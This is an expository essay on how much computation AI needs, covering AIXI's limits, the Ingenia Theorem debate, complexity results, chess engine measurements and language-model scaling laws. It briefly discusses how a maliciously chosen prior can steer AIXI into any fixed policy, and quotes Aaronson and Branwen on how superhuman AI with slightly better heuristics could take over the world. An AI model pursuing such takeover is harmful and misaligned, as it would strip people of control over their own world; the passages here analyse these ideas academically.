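If each program more realistically gets 10^15 steps, the maximum program length that the one-kilogram machine can search falls to 22 bytes, and it would take the age of the universe to choose a single action. The machine must also search for proofs. Checking every proof up to length L takes about L^2 × 2^L steps, so it could only check proofs of up to 26 bytes, and a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program itself.

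Hutter also considered a version that plans by listing every possible future. With 4 possible actions and 16 possible observations per turn, each turn multiplies the number of futures by 64. Looking 38 turns ahead would mean considering 2^228 futures, which is more than the machine could do even if prediction took no computing.

### Why this is a limit on one algorithm

Physics rules out AIXItl for programs of any useful length, but it rules out only the method of trying every program, just as it rules out trying every 256-bit encryption key. Similarly, no computer could finish sorting a billion items by trying every possible order, but merge sort can sort them with 29 billion comparisons.

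Working AI systems are programs far too long for AIXItl to find. A trillion-parameter language model takes up about 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so trying every possible setting would take 2^(1.6 × 10^13) attempts. The largest known training run took only 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 2^89. Training takes far less computation because it calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts them all together. Evolution also produced humans without trying every possible genome. The human genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, which allows 2^(6 × 10^9) possibilities, but Lloyd and Reilly estimate that all life has made or broken at most 10^52 chemical bonds, or about 2^173.

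Genewein and colleagues discuss this in connection with the idea that intelligence is mostly search, which would imply that more computing brings more search and therefore more intelligence. They note that simply giving brute-force search more computing fails in nearly every realistic domain. The large gains have come from searching better, for example by estimating how good a position is instead of playing out every continuation.

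Dettmers assumed that each gain in performance multiplies the resources needed by a constant factor. Something similar is provably true of AIXItl, where each additional bit of program length doubles the computation needed. This doesn't establish whether the same is true of other methods.

### Cheaper approximations

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built an agent that approximates AIXI on an ordinary computer. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors that look only at recent events, and sampled possible futures instead of listing them all. The agent learned simple games such as tic-tac-toe and a reduced version of Pac-Man from experience. Genewein and colleagues cite this work as progress but say the theory of universal AI has not been the main source of modern developments.

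In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness turned the Legg-Hutter measure into a practical test that draws random programs as environments and averages an agent's rewards across them. Because the sample is finite, the test can only estimate the true average.

Another approach is to change the weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior", proposed in 2002, gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. If two programs have the same length and one takes twice as long, it gets half the weight. This makes the prior computable, since a program that has been running for a very long time can add almost nothing to the total. It also builds in the assumption that whatever produces our observations does so with little computation. According to Genewein and colleagues, agents based on the speed prior are still impractical.

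Genewein and colleagues find a closer link between universal AI and today's systems in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Better prediction allows shorter encoding, so reducing a model's prediction error is the same as finding a more compact description of its training data. Solomonoff's method is the ideal form of this compression, and a large network trained on varied enough data could in principle approach it. They therefore describe pretraining as a "resource-bounded approximation" of universal compression that improves with scale. Developers would turn the predictor into an agent by adding planning, as AIXI does, though AIQI shows that the predictor could do much of the planning too.

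This gives some reason to think current methods could achieve a lot. But the same report calls the arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and lists continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weaknesses of current models. The comparison with Solomonoff's method also gives no rate at which a network approaches the ideal, so researchers have to measure how prediction improves with compute.

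### Strong predictors have to be complex

Solomonoff's method is simple to state but impossible to run. Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no method can be simple, general and computable at once.

The proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence by writing down, at each position, the opposite of the bit it predicts. The predictor is wrong about every bit of this sequence, and the program that produces the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it only adds an instruction to flip each bit. So every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also proved that predictors only slightly more complex than this are enough.

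He notes that the argument also works for computing time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. If a predictor uses T steps on each bit, the sequence that defeats it takes only slightly more than T steps per bit to produce. Predicting every sequence that can be produced in up to T steps per bit therefore takes about T steps per bit. This is a true compute requirement, with a stated task and a proof that covers all programs. But the task is far harder than anything people do, because it includes sequences designed to defeat the predictor.

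Legg's result about complexity is also less restrictive than it sounds, because only sequences that are extremely slow to produce need a complex predictor. In such a sequence, reaching the nth bit takes at least 2^n steps for infinitely many n. A single short program can learn to predict all other computable sequences. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one whose output matches those bits. This takes about 2^(2n+2) steps in total, so Lloyd's one-kilogram machine would use up its 2^227 operations after seeing only 112 bits. A predictor can therefore be short and general if it has almost unlimited time. Practical predictors have to save time, and one way is to store knowledge they would otherwise have to work out.

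Legg's last theorem shows that, above a certain complexity, mathematicians cannot prove that a particular program can learn every sequence up to that complexity, even if it can. He estimates this threshold at around 1,000 bits. He thinks developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment.

### The choice of computer

How long a program must be depends on the computer that runs it. This matters little for prediction, because any universal computer can imitate any other using a fixed translation program. If the translation program is 500 bits long, switching computers adds at most about 500 to the limit on the number of mistakes.

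AIXI has no such protection. In their paper on bad priors, Leike and Hutter construct a computer that makes AIXI follow any given computable policy. They define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first deviation. Then they choose a computer on which this environment has a very short program, so it gets about half of the total weight. AIXI will now follow the policy as long as it expects more than a small amount ε of reward from doing so. It never learns that its real environment wouldn't punish a deviation, because the only way to find out is to deviate.

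For example, suppose the task is to predict bits and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI will be right a third of the time, while an agent that guesses at random will be right half the time. If we use an ordinary computer to score this version of AIXI, the Legg-Hutter score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. There is also a computer that gives nearly the highest possible score to an agent that does nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of computer.

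The least compute needed to come close to the maximum score could be almost zero or extremely large, depending on which computer defines the weights. This is a serious problem for using the score to find a compute requirement.

No one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural computer, so we can't yet solve the problem by allowing only natural ones. We could require that the computer and an ordinary one can imitate each other using short translation programs, but Leike and Hutter's malicious computer can meet this condition quite well. If ε is one in a thousand, it needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary computer. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, also points out that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary computer.

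*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects any preference for simple environments. It argues that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't justify giving them more weight.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of the worlds it considers can contain AIXI or another agent like it. It treats its own calculations as taking place outside the world, where they use no energy, take no time and can't break down.

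*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) develops a version of universal AI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that contains the agent. To let such agents reason about one another without an infinite regress, the theory gives them a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random.

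This changes how the agent behaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In standard game theory, betrayal is the rational choice even against an exact copy of oneself. An embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and cooperate. However, no computer can implement the oracle, so this theory doesn't provide an operation count either.

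### All computable worlds and this one

People want AI to work in this world, so its average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong thing to measure. Hutter himself says that a robot can't start from scratch as AIXI does, because its battery might run out before the robot learns to recharge it. Animals survive because they have reflexes and inborn behaviour, or parents who protect them while they learn.

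Prior knowledge can greatly reduce how much an agent has to learn. In Solomonoff's method, the limit on total prediction error is proportional to K(μ), the complexity of the environment. If the agent first receives some information z, the limit becomes roughly proportional to K(μ|z), the length of the shortest description of the environment for someone who already has z. A physics textbook, for instance, could save an agent many experiments. An AI trained on the internet starts with a great deal of such information.

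Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the theory to tasks that matter to people. A strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A softer option is to keep all computable tasks but give more weight to the ones that matter. They also accept that a specialized algorithm, such as a large language model, may outperform AIXI on a particular set of tests, though AIXI would do better once the set became broad enough.

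### Fundamental limits and concrete abilities

The DeepMind report also has a table of six limits that would apply even to a superintelligence, and physical limits on computing are only one of them. Another is that experiments have to run in real time unless they can be simulated accurately. Building things also requires time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make. Measurements have finite precision, which limits prediction and control. Complexity theory limits what computers can solve in practice, and logic makes some questions impossible for any computation to answer.

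Universal AI theory adds one precise limit to these, the minimum amount of data a learner needs on average. But as Genewein and colleagues concede, the table doesn't make it easy to predict specific abilities, such as "curing" ageing. A trial of a treatment for ageing could take decades, unless a simulation of the human body were accurate enough to replace it. None of the six limits shows whether such a simulation is feasible or how many operations it would take.

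## A claimed proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how many steps a task needs. Some of its theorems cover every possible program, so they could provide a minimum number of operations, which physics can't. In 2024 a group of cognitive scientists announced a theorem of this kind and concluded that no method can learn human-like intelligence from data in a feasible amount of time.

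Direct proofs that a task needs a certain number of steps, such as the one for comparison sorting and Legg's result on universal predictors, are rare. For most problems that look hard, complexity theorists can show only that one is at least as hard as another.

### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps a program takes grows with n, the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n^2 or n^3. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one.

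The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition has three parts and holds if at least one part does, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets every condition. Checking one assignment takes a single pass through the list, but 100 variables allow 1.3 × 10^30 assignments. Most complexity theorists believe that no program can solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which would mean that P and NP are different classes. As of early December 2026, nobody had proved this.

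A reduction is a fast way to translate every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, 3-SAT reduces to the problem of finding a given number of points in a network that are all linked to one another. For a list of m conditions, the network has three points per condition, one for each of its parts. Two points are linked if they belong to different conditions and don't contradict each other. The conditions can all hold together exactly when the network has m points that are all linked to one another. A fast program for finding such groups would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

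A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and both of these problems are NP-hard. NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast program for an NP-hard problem must fail on some inputs, but those inputs could be rare or unimportant in practice. A fast program does exist for lists in which each condition has only two parts instead of three.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

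Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, encoded in n bits, with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program A, at most K bits long, that satisfies

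Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s, so a random choice looks human with probability |B_s|/|B|. The program has to beat that probability by a margin ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. For example, if situations are 1,000 bits long, the margin is 1/n^2, and one of the two possible behaviours is human-like, the program has to be right only 50.0001 percent of the time. The learning method can also fail on most attempts, because it has to find such a program only with probability δ(n), which can be just as small.

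The other conditions also make the task easier. The data contain no errors, Ingenia can use any present or future learning method, and a program that meets the standard is certain to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thinking is a form of computation. They reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

### How the proof works

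The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example is a string x of n bits with a label y that is 0 or 1, and one of two things is guaranteed:

- some fast program of at most k bits gets every label right;
- no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The problem is to determine which of these two cases is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the cases are very different.

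Now suppose someone has a fast learning method M that performs Ingenia's task. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each string x as a situation and each label y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M many times and test each resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a probability δ(n) of finding a program that beats chance. When δ(n) is one in 10,000, for instance, 50,000 runs have a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If no good program exists, M can't find one, and enough test examples will expose any lucky guesses. M would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. If that is impossible, as is usually assumed, M can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

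They conclude from the proof that AGI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future, and that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They apply the same conclusion to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They call existing systems "decoys" that look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

The theorem concerns only the compute needed to find a program, so Byrnes could still be right that a human-level mind would run on a gaming computer.

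### One symbol for two distributions

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that D changes meaning partway through the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a program can sample quickly, because M has to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance provides. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on many of these distributions.

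One such distribution takes its labels from a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but produces output that looks random. Human behaviour has far more structure, which a learning method can use. For example, people who play chess follow the rules. Guerzhoy compares the argument to saying that a particular list of conditions is hard to satisfy because 3-SAT is NP-hard, without checking whether each condition has only two parts, which would make the problem easy.

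This objection also undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Perfect data make the task easier, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder, and van Rooij and colleagues don't prove that the task is easier overall.

The main answer so far from van Rooij and her coauthors predates the criticism. By Guerzhoy's account, both the paper and a social media post by van Rooij stress that the proof covers only distributions that a program can sample quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this condition excludes too little, because it still allows distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no person would produce.

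To repair the proof, someone would first have to define human-like behaviour mathematically. A reduction has to turn every instance of a known hard problem into a problem about human behaviour, which is impossible while "human-like" just means whatever people might do. The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method, because some methods suit particular data very well even though no method is best on all possible data.

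Guerzhoy considers one possible repair to the proof. People can carry out algorithms, so records of their behaviour might include examples that no method can learn from. But people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become much easier if the data include these intermediate steps. Without them, learning might be impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when someone encrypts a message with a secret random key.

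Restricting the theorem to human behaviour creates another difficulty. If D is one fixed distribution and a suitable program exists, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then there is a fast method that ignores the data and prints that program. Nobody knows how to write the program, but the theorem is supposed to cover every possible method, known or unknown. NP-hardness applies only to a large family of problems, so a repaired theorem would need a family of human-like distributions, which no one has defined.

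Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable. He shows that the theorem leaves the question open.

### Learning that demonstrably works

The same proof appears to rule out learning that already works. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, the collection on which AlexNet set its record in 2012. Every step of the proof stays the same, because it assumes only that a program can sample D quickly. The proof would also apply to the trivial task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below a certain level.

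Van Rooij and colleagues expect critics to point to successful systems, and answer that these systems still make errors people wouldn't. However, the standard in their theorem is only slightly better than chance. In the ImageNet contest, which had 1,000 categories, a random guess is right 0.1 percent of the time, and AlexNet's first guess was right about 60 percent of the time.

Language models also do far better than chance. The billion-parameter Pythia model averages 2.98 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among about 8 equally likely tokens instead of its full vocabulary of about 50,000. Predicting text is only a small part of human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues explicitly include language among the abilities that AI can't approximate, and they say existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard.

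Children are another counterexample. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child is a machine that learns human-like behaviour from experience in a feasible amount of time. The structure of a newborn's brain is an inductive bias in Guerzhoy's sense, and the Ingenia Theorem doesn't measure how hard it would be for engineers to create one as good.

### Why hard problems need not limit AI

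Even a correct hardness theorem might barely limit what AI can do. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to people who use complexity theory to argue that superhuman AI would have only modest effects. One of them, Ramez Naam, supposed that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N^2 units of effort. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The new mind would have about 70 percent of the AI's own intelligence, so there would be no runaway improvement.

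Branwen replies that the wider argument needs several questionable premises. It assumes that important tasks are hard, that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.

Many NP-hard problems are manageable in practice. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. For a list of 1,904,711 cities around the world, they found a route within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. An AI can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. For example, a robot that is bad at finding its way by sight can follow barcodes on a warehouse floor.

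Approximation doesn't always help, though. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to guarantee even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. One of these problems is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8 percent of the best possible number, and guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard. This too is a worst-case result, so a program may do much better on the networks that people care about.

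Branwen also points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors, such as hardware speed. How much these factors matter depends on the problem. A machine a thousand times faster can handle inputs 32 times as long if the number of steps grows as n^2, but only 10 more variables if it grows as 2^n. So for problems that really are exponential, the premise that the best agent is only slightly ahead is about right, and Branwen's case depends more on typical inputs and approximate answers.

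It also depends on small advantages having large effects. Branwen argues that such advantages can compound, and that people can run many copies of a successful AI. If two players compete repeatedly and one has a 51 percent chance of winning each round, that player has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead after 10,000 rounds. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, similarly says that to take over the world, robots would only need better "imperfect heuristics" than the ones people got from evolution, not the ability to solve every NP problem quickly.

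These arguments weaken the case that computational hardness limits AI's influence. They don't establish how much computing superhuman AI needs, because they don't show how good a heuristic can be with a given amount of computing.

### What the bounds assume

Even if someone repaired the Ingenia Theorem, it would still depend on the unproved conjecture that P and NP differ. Strictly speaking, it requires a slightly stronger version of that conjecture, which also covers programs that make random choices.

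According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture in November 2026, without relying on any such assumption. They proved that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. The proofs concern the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers. Each way of choosing n entries, one from each row and column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any polynomial in n. Complexity theorists have long considered this result a warm-up for P and NP, but it doesn't settle whether those two are different.

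Even a proof that P and NP differ would give only a weak limit on computing. It would show that the number of steps needed for an NP-hard problem grows faster than every polynomial in n, the input's length in bits. But n^(log2 log2 n) also grows faster than every polynomial, and it is only about 10^10 for an input of 1,000 bits. For a million bits it is about 8 × 10^25, less than the training compute of Grok 4. Van Rooij and colleagues write that learning in realistic situations must take an "astronomical" amount of resources, but this doesn't follow from NP-hardness without a stronger assumption about how fast the number of steps grows.

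The usual stronger assumption was the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), that for some constant c above zero, every program for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention two "candidate refutations" of ETH, and these have held up. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations in October 2026, with versions that a computer can check. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

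Researchers had used ETH to derive many other lower bounds, such as that finding the largest group of fully linked points in a network takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that these bounds could still be true, but ETH no longer supports them. The new algorithm gives no improvement for some other NP problems, including the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. P and NP could still be different, and the Ingenia Theorem doesn't depend on ETH.

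The refutation also shows that a theorem about how running time grows can be a poor guide to the number of steps a real computer would take. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best proven bound does anything other than exhaustive search only on inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. Lloyd estimates that the universe can store about 10^90 bits, or 2^299, so no computer could hold such an input.

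## Measured compute requirements in chess and language models

No one has proved how many operations it takes to play chess or write software as well as a person does, but researchers can count how many a working program uses. Each count shows how many operations are enough, though fewer might do.

Chess offers some of the best measurements because players have Elo ratings, which are based on their results against one another. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent of the points against them, and one rated 400 points above should score 91 percent. Garry Kasparov, the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,850.

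### Deep Blue's 40 billion positions per move

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. It searched through possible moves and replies, scored the positions it reached, and chose the move that led to the best score against the strongest replies. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the 480 special-purpose chips that did most of the computation. Together they examined about 200 million positions per second, or close to 40 billion per move.

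An ordinary processor would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of these chips did for each position. By that conversion, Deep Blue did the work of 8 × 10^12 instructions per second, or 1.6 × 10^15 per move. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) put its speed at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, so the conversion is uncertain by a factor of two or three.

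Deep Blue already used alpha-beta pruning, which skips the remaining replies to a move once the program finds one that refutes it. Hsu estimates that this made a search of that size up to 40 billion times faster.

Winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2006 as the year programs overtook the best human players. The program Rybka 1.2 was then rated 2,902, and the highest human rating was 2,851.

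### Kasparov's level with 83,000 positions

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how well a modern chess program would play on old computers. He used Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, and limited how many positions it could search. He estimated that it would match Kasparov at 68 million instructions per second, roughly the speed of a home computer from 1994. By Hsu's figure, that is less than 1/100,000 of Deep Blue's speed.

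A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke published ratings for different amounts of search. These are some of them:

| Positions per move | Elo rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

By interpolation, Stockfish 8 reaches a rating of 2,850 when it examines about 83,000 positions per move, roughly 1/480,000 as many as Deep Blue. Hippke now gives 1997 as the year when a home computer could have done this, which is hard to reconcile with his own figures. A Pentium from 1995 could examine 6,200 positions per second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move that he assumes, which corresponds to a rating of almost 3,000 in the table.

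To compare operations, we also need to know how much work each position takes. Hippke lists a 500-megahertz Pentium III at 127,000 positions per second, or about 4,000 clock cycles per position. At one instruction per cycle, Stockfish needs about 3 × 10^8 instructions per move to play at Kasparov's level, about five million times fewer than Deep Blue used. This factor may be too large, because Hsu's figure of 40,000 instructions per Deep Blue position was an upper one, and Stockfish's ratings come from games against other programs. Even if Stockfish needed 546,000 positions per move, which Hippke rates at 3,097, it would still use about 700,000 times fewer instructions than Deep Blue.

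Physical limits did not change between 1997 and 2016, so IBM's engineers could not have learned from them that their machine used hundreds of thousands of times more computation than necessary. We still don't know the true requirement. Hippke suspected that programs for very slow machines had little room left to improve, but this was a guess.

Extra computing also brings smaller and smaller rating gains. In Hippke's full results, doubling the search from 4,300 positions adds 335 Elo points, while the last doubling, to 17.5 million, adds only 14. Dettmers's formula, in which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of performance, doesn't fit chess performance measured in Elo points.

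### Playing without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to play chess without looking ahead. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. It earned a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs.

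The program can play without searching because Stockfish searched beforehand. To create the training data, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16 evaluate moves from 10 million human games. This produced 15 billion evaluations and took the equivalent of 24 years on one processor. Counting only the computation used during play would omit the computation used to create this data.

The computation during play is also large. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) estimates it at 4.3 × 10^11 FLOP per move, over a thousand times the number of instructions Stockfish 8 needs to match Kasparov. The paper's own transformer plays slightly better with 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP per move. It has nearly as many parameters, but it chooses a move in one pass instead of evaluating each legal move separately. It also better represents how squares relate to one another. For a bishop, for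 example, the squares on its diagonals matter more than its immediate neighbours.

Two years later, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved this representation further. The new design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, and helped it beat Stockfish in tournaments. The researchers also used the design to predict people's moves. A model with 5 million parameters was right 55.4 percent of the time, almost matching the 55.7 percent of an earlier model with 355 million.

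General language models are much worse at chess. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 was rated 1,755 against other programs, though it is far larger than their transformer. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, as far as its authors knew, no language model had yet reached competition level by reasoning in words. It gives Stockfish's rating in April 2026 as 3,652.

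### Training a superhuman program in 2.5 days

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, September 2026) reports how little computing a program can now use to learn chess. Braun's neural network started with random settings and learned only by playing against itself. After 2.5 days of training on eight consumer graphics cards, it reached a rating of 3,251 when allowed 100,000 searches per move. Braun estimates that these searches take less than five seconds.

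Training included about 100 billion search steps. The network has 6.3 million parameters and applies most of them to each of the board's 64 squares, so one evaluation takes about 8 × 10^8 operations. If every search step needed an evaluation, training took about 10^20 operations. This total excludes the earlier training runs in which Braun developed the method, just as Hippke's figures exclude the computing used to develop Stockfish.

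Braun rated his network by playing it against Stockfish 13, a program from 2021, limited to fixed numbers of positions per move. His results imply that Stockfish 13 had a rating of about 2,700 with 20,000 positions and 2,960 with 50,000. It would therefore reach Kasparov's level with about 34,000 positions, compared with 83,000 for the 2016 version. The rating scales may differ somewhat, and each position takes more computation in the newer program because it uses a neural network. Stockfish has continued to improve, and its developers report that version 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

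### The scaling law for language models

Language models have no exact equivalent of an Elo rating against people, but researchers can precisely measure how well a model predicts text. A model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. In 2020, a team including Jared Kaplan, one of the physicists Carlsmith had consulted, showed that loss falls smoothly as models get larger and train on more text.

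Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406, a = 0.34, B = 411 and b = 0.28.

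Chinchilla, the model introduced in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", had 70 billion parameters (N) and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Training takes about 6ND FLOP, or 5.9 × 10^23 in this case. The paper's formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

With ten times the compute, a developer could make both N and D about 3.2 times larger. The second term would fall to 0.056 and the third to 0.118, for a loss of 1.86. On average, the model would give the correct token about 7 percent more probability. The next tenfold increase would lower the loss by only 0.05.

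Developers still use laws of this form to plan training runs. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones fail in some cases. The constants are less certain. When researchers at Epoch AI reanalysed Hoffmann's data in 2024, they got E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The law also covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) that an S-shaped curve fits better, and that performance levels off at different heights for different training methods.

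### Why a power law?

One explanation is geometric. A text or image consists of many numbers, but realistic ones may vary in only d independent ways. A network with N parameters can divide this d-dimensional space into about N regions and make a simple approximation in each. The width of each region shrinks as N^(−1/d), which is slow when d is large. Utkarsh Sharma and Kaplan (2020) argued that the loss should then fall as N^(−4/d), and found good agreement in small networks trained on artificial data with a chosen d. For Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34, d would be about 12.

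Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that prediction consists of many separate skills and that a network learns the most frequently needed ones first. If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), then after a network has learned n skills, the loss from the rest is roughly proportional to n^(−a). If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to N, this loss is the A/N^a term.

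The same theory predicts how loss depends on data. A network needs some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it, so it learns about D^(1/(1+a)) skills from D tokens, and its loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). Hutter had derived the same exponent in 2021 from a simple model of learning. If a is 0.34, the exponent for data should be 0.25. This is close to Hoffmann's 0.28 but not to Epoch AI's corrected value of 0.37, so the available fits don't settle whether the theory is right.

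Both explanations depend on the structure of the data. They describe how quickly a certain kind of learner improves, but do not establish whether another kind could reach the same loss with far less compute.

### From prediction to ability

A scaling law for loss would give us a compute requirement only if we knew how low the loss must be for a model to have a given ability. The relationship between loss and ability isn't simple, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower its loss by learning spelling, football results or algebra, and the average doesn't show which of these it learned.

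Small improvements in reliability can also make a large difference on long tasks. The computer scientist Boaz Barak pointed out in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) that a model with a 5 percent chance of error at each step may go badly wrong in a conversation of more than 20 steps. If the errors are independent, such a model completes 20 steps without error 36 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a model with a 1 percent chance of error at each step.

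Some abilities appear to arrive suddenly for this reason, although other reasons are possible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind safety plan (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on the background assumption that general capabilities grow without large jumps when compute and research effort grow gradually. This assumption concerns general capability, so it could hold even if individual skills jump.

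### Epoch AI's direct approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the "direct approach", a way to estimate a model's ability from its loss, L. The approach uses an ideal judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. If E is the unpredictability of human text, the judge gains an average of L − E in evidence from each token of model output, or about k(L − E) after k tokens.

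Suppose the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, which requires ln 100, or about 4.6, units of evidence. Chinchilla's L − E is about 0.25 per token, so the judge needs about 19 tokens. For a model to go undetected through a 10,000-token scientific paper, L − E would have to be below 0.00046. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that a model whose papers are indistinguishable from a scientist's could do the scientist's writing and reasoning. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to train such a model.

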